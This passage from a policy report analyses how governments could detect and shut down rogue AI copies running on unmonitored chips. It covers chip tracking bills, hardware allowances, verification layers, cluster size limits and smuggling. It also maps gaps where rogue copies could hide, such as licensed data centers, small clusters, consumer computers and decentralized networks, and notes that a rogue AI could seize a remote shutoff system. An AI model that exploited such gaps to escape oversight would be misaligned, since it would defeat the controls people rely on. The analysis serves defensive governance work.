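The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's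 account.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the act would join two other chip bills in the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a set of chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his support as the last approval that three chip-export bills needed. The defense bill was not yet law.

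Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, so it would miss rogue copies running on a chip in an approved building. The act also covers only exported chips, while an estimated 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 went to the United States.

Future chips could limit computing directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 security blocks on each chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Each block tracks an allowance that falls as the chip works and that only an authorized license can renew. A stolen chip would eventually stop working, whatever it was running, so nobody would have to distinguish rogue from legitimate inference. But rogue copies running in a licensed data center would use that data center's allowance.

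The same paper cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will be less than 3% of the total four years later, but they could still run a large population of rogue AIs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for tracking down old chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. However, old chips usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

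### Six layers of international verification

International verification is the only one of the four proposals meant to work against a government that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues describe six ways for countries to check on one another:

1. Security features inside AI chips keep records of what each chip did.
2. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work.
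3. Sensors such as power meters estimate the total computing, while trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs protect and reward employees who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies gather their own information.

Baker and colleagues call these methods layers because they are largely independent. A complete version of any one could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several would compensate for the weaknesses of each. The first might leave the smallest margin of error, but countries may have to replace insecure chips to use it. Some versions of the second and third could work with existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

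The other three layers need little new technology, but they depend on people knowing about the violation. That assumption is reasonable for a secret government project, which needs engineers, technicians and managers, but weaker for rogue AI. If copies of an AI have taken over part of a developer's cluster, there may be no human accomplice, and the staff would report the intrusion only if they knew about it. Whistleblowers and interviews are more useful when human accomplices run a private site, because the site needs people to install servers, cooling and power lines.

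Inspections could also expose trade secrets, because a foreign inspector who can re-run a company's work might steal its model. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides have physically secured. The sensitive data would stay inside, and the inspector would learn only whether the declared work passed the check. These clusters don't exist yet, and building them would cost money. But Baker and colleagues point out that good verification could replace some blanket export bans, so American chip companies might earn more.

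### What a size limit leaves out

Proposed rules differ on what counts as a large cluster. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of chips to exempt smaller projects. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, set a much lower one. Their draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

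The table compares four limits, using 5,000 chips to represent "thousands". For each one, it shows how many sites there would be if all 17.1 million H100-equivalents were in clusters exactly at that limit, and how many copies with 25,000-token inputs each site could run.

| Limit | H100-equivalents | Sites worldwide | Copies per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 1.07 million | 320 |
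| Scope of Baker and colleagues | 5,000 | 3,420 | 100,000 |
| Sanders's 20 megawatts | 18,000 | 950 | 360,000 |
| Cluster reporting in the revoked US order | 100,000 | 171 | 2 million |

A high limit is easy to administer but leaves room for a very large rogue population. Lowering it would greatly reduce that room but could require far more inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Inspecting 3,420 sites would mean covering about five times as many, and 1.07 million sites would be about 1,500 times as many. With two resident inspectors per site, as at American nuclear plants, 1.07 million sites would require 2.1 million inspectors.

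Real computing is much more concentrated than this. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database account for an estimated 44% of it. If the remaining 9.6 million H100-equivalents were all in clusters exactly at the limit, there would be about 600,000 sites with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,900 with a limit of 5,000. Scher and colleagues would also avoid many inspections by moving smaller clusters into shared data centers, where the owners could still use them remotely. Any count of sites will go out of date quickly as capacity grows.

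The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which their treaty requires approval and monitoring for training. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. Banned training is therefore impractical on an unmonitored cluster, but the same cluster could run hundreds of copies of an existing model from the first day.

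Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that existing AIs are doing nothing dangerous. They say they don't know how hard it would be to monitor inference. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't capable enough for their inference to contribute much to superintelligence. They say governments need more invasive controls if a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already exists. Their treaty is thus designed to keep anyone from having to search for a rogue population.

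The limit would also become less useful as AI improves. A thousand copies with 25,000-token inputs need about 50 H100-equivalents, or three times the treaty limit. A year later, at the sixfold annual improvement assumed earlier, they would need about 8, or half the limit. Scher and colleagues face the same problem with training, because they expect the operations needed for a given ability to fall by a factor of three each year. Their treaty would therefore restrict research on better AI methods as well as chips. They call this regrettable but necessary, because otherwise ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

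### Finding sites and chips outside the rules

**Undeclared data centers.** Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000, which draw about 11 megawatts, have electrical substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could also visit aluminum smelters and other plants that use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They base these estimates on judgment rather than on a test with hidden sites.

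Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a site once they know where it is, but finding an unknown site is much harder. Ben Cottier, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% as much computing capacity as the world's largest AI data center.

For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely more on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants. Parshall's comparison of utility meters might also help, but a utility would need a reason to investigate, because many legitimate businesses draw as much power as a small group of chips.

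The search could also take too long. Under the treaty's proposed schedule, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest covered clusters would take two years. If computing needs fall sixfold a year, as assumed, a thousand copies that now need 50 H100-equivalents would by then need only one or two.

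Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is 0.6 to 6% of 17.1 million, and at 20 copies per chip, the smuggled chips could run 2 to 20 million copies. Most buyers presumably want them for ordinary AI work, but the tenfold range shows how poorly outsiders can track them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

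Location checks should help with new chips, but many older ones would need an update that their owners may refuse to install. Informants could help with both new and older chips. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, but the bill still needed House approval.

None of the size limits would cover a single gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to do so even if they could. This gap matters most for threats that require only a fixed level of ability.

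**Decentralized networks.** A network of privately owned chips may have no large site to license and no cloud company to identify the customers. The draft treaty counts chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, so it would cover many of these networks, but enforcing it would mean identifying the owners, possibly in dozens of countries. Baker and colleagues also want verifiers to rule out large decentralized collections of chips. The best leads may be the records a network uses to match customers with machines and pay the owners.

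**Uncooperative states.** Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that hadn't joined, and could also stop renting computing to them. Neither measure would affect chips already in those countries. Foreign agencies might find a large site by satellite, but they would have trouble learning what it was running.

A state that refuses inspections may still want to remove rogue copies from its own machines. Like an honest operator, it could use a warning about suspicious accounts or network addresses without letting anyone inspect its data centers. Exchanging such warnings might be easier than negotiating inspections, but it wouldn't help if the state itself were protecting the rogue group.

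Rules aimed only at the leading AI companies would miss a lot of computing even in cooperative countries, because those companies probably use less than half of the world's total. Epoch AI expects they may have a much larger share within a few years. Such rules would then cover more, but most of the other gaps would remain.

### Who controls the monitoring

A system that can find rogue AI can also help a government watch its citizens or cripple a competitor. The danger is greatest when monitors can switch chips off. The draft treaty allows for chips that its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could disable remotely. Anyone who took control of this shutoff system, including a rogue AI, could shut down legitimate computing on a huge scale.

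Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty, but consider the current course more dangerous. They argue that if one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That danger is a reason to accept some risk of abuse in a treaty that prevents superintelligence. It is a weaker argument for a national monitoring system that doesn't restrict AI development, because people would live with the risk of abuse without that benefit.

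Baker and colleagues would reduce the danger by monitoring only large-scale computing, keeping the data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The draft treaty similarly lets each member of the Executive Council veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Vetoes protect governments from one another but not citizens from their own government, so domestic monitoring would need other limits, such as courts and public reporting.

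Shared control also takes time, and rogue copies can do useful work within minutes. One solution is to separate finding copies from stopping them. A site's owner could shut down its own machines immediately, while outsiders would need joint approval to shut them down.

The Chip Security Act avoids most of this problem by not requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes the relevant clause. Under that version, a location check could reveal that a chip was missing, but someone would still have to find it and turn it off.
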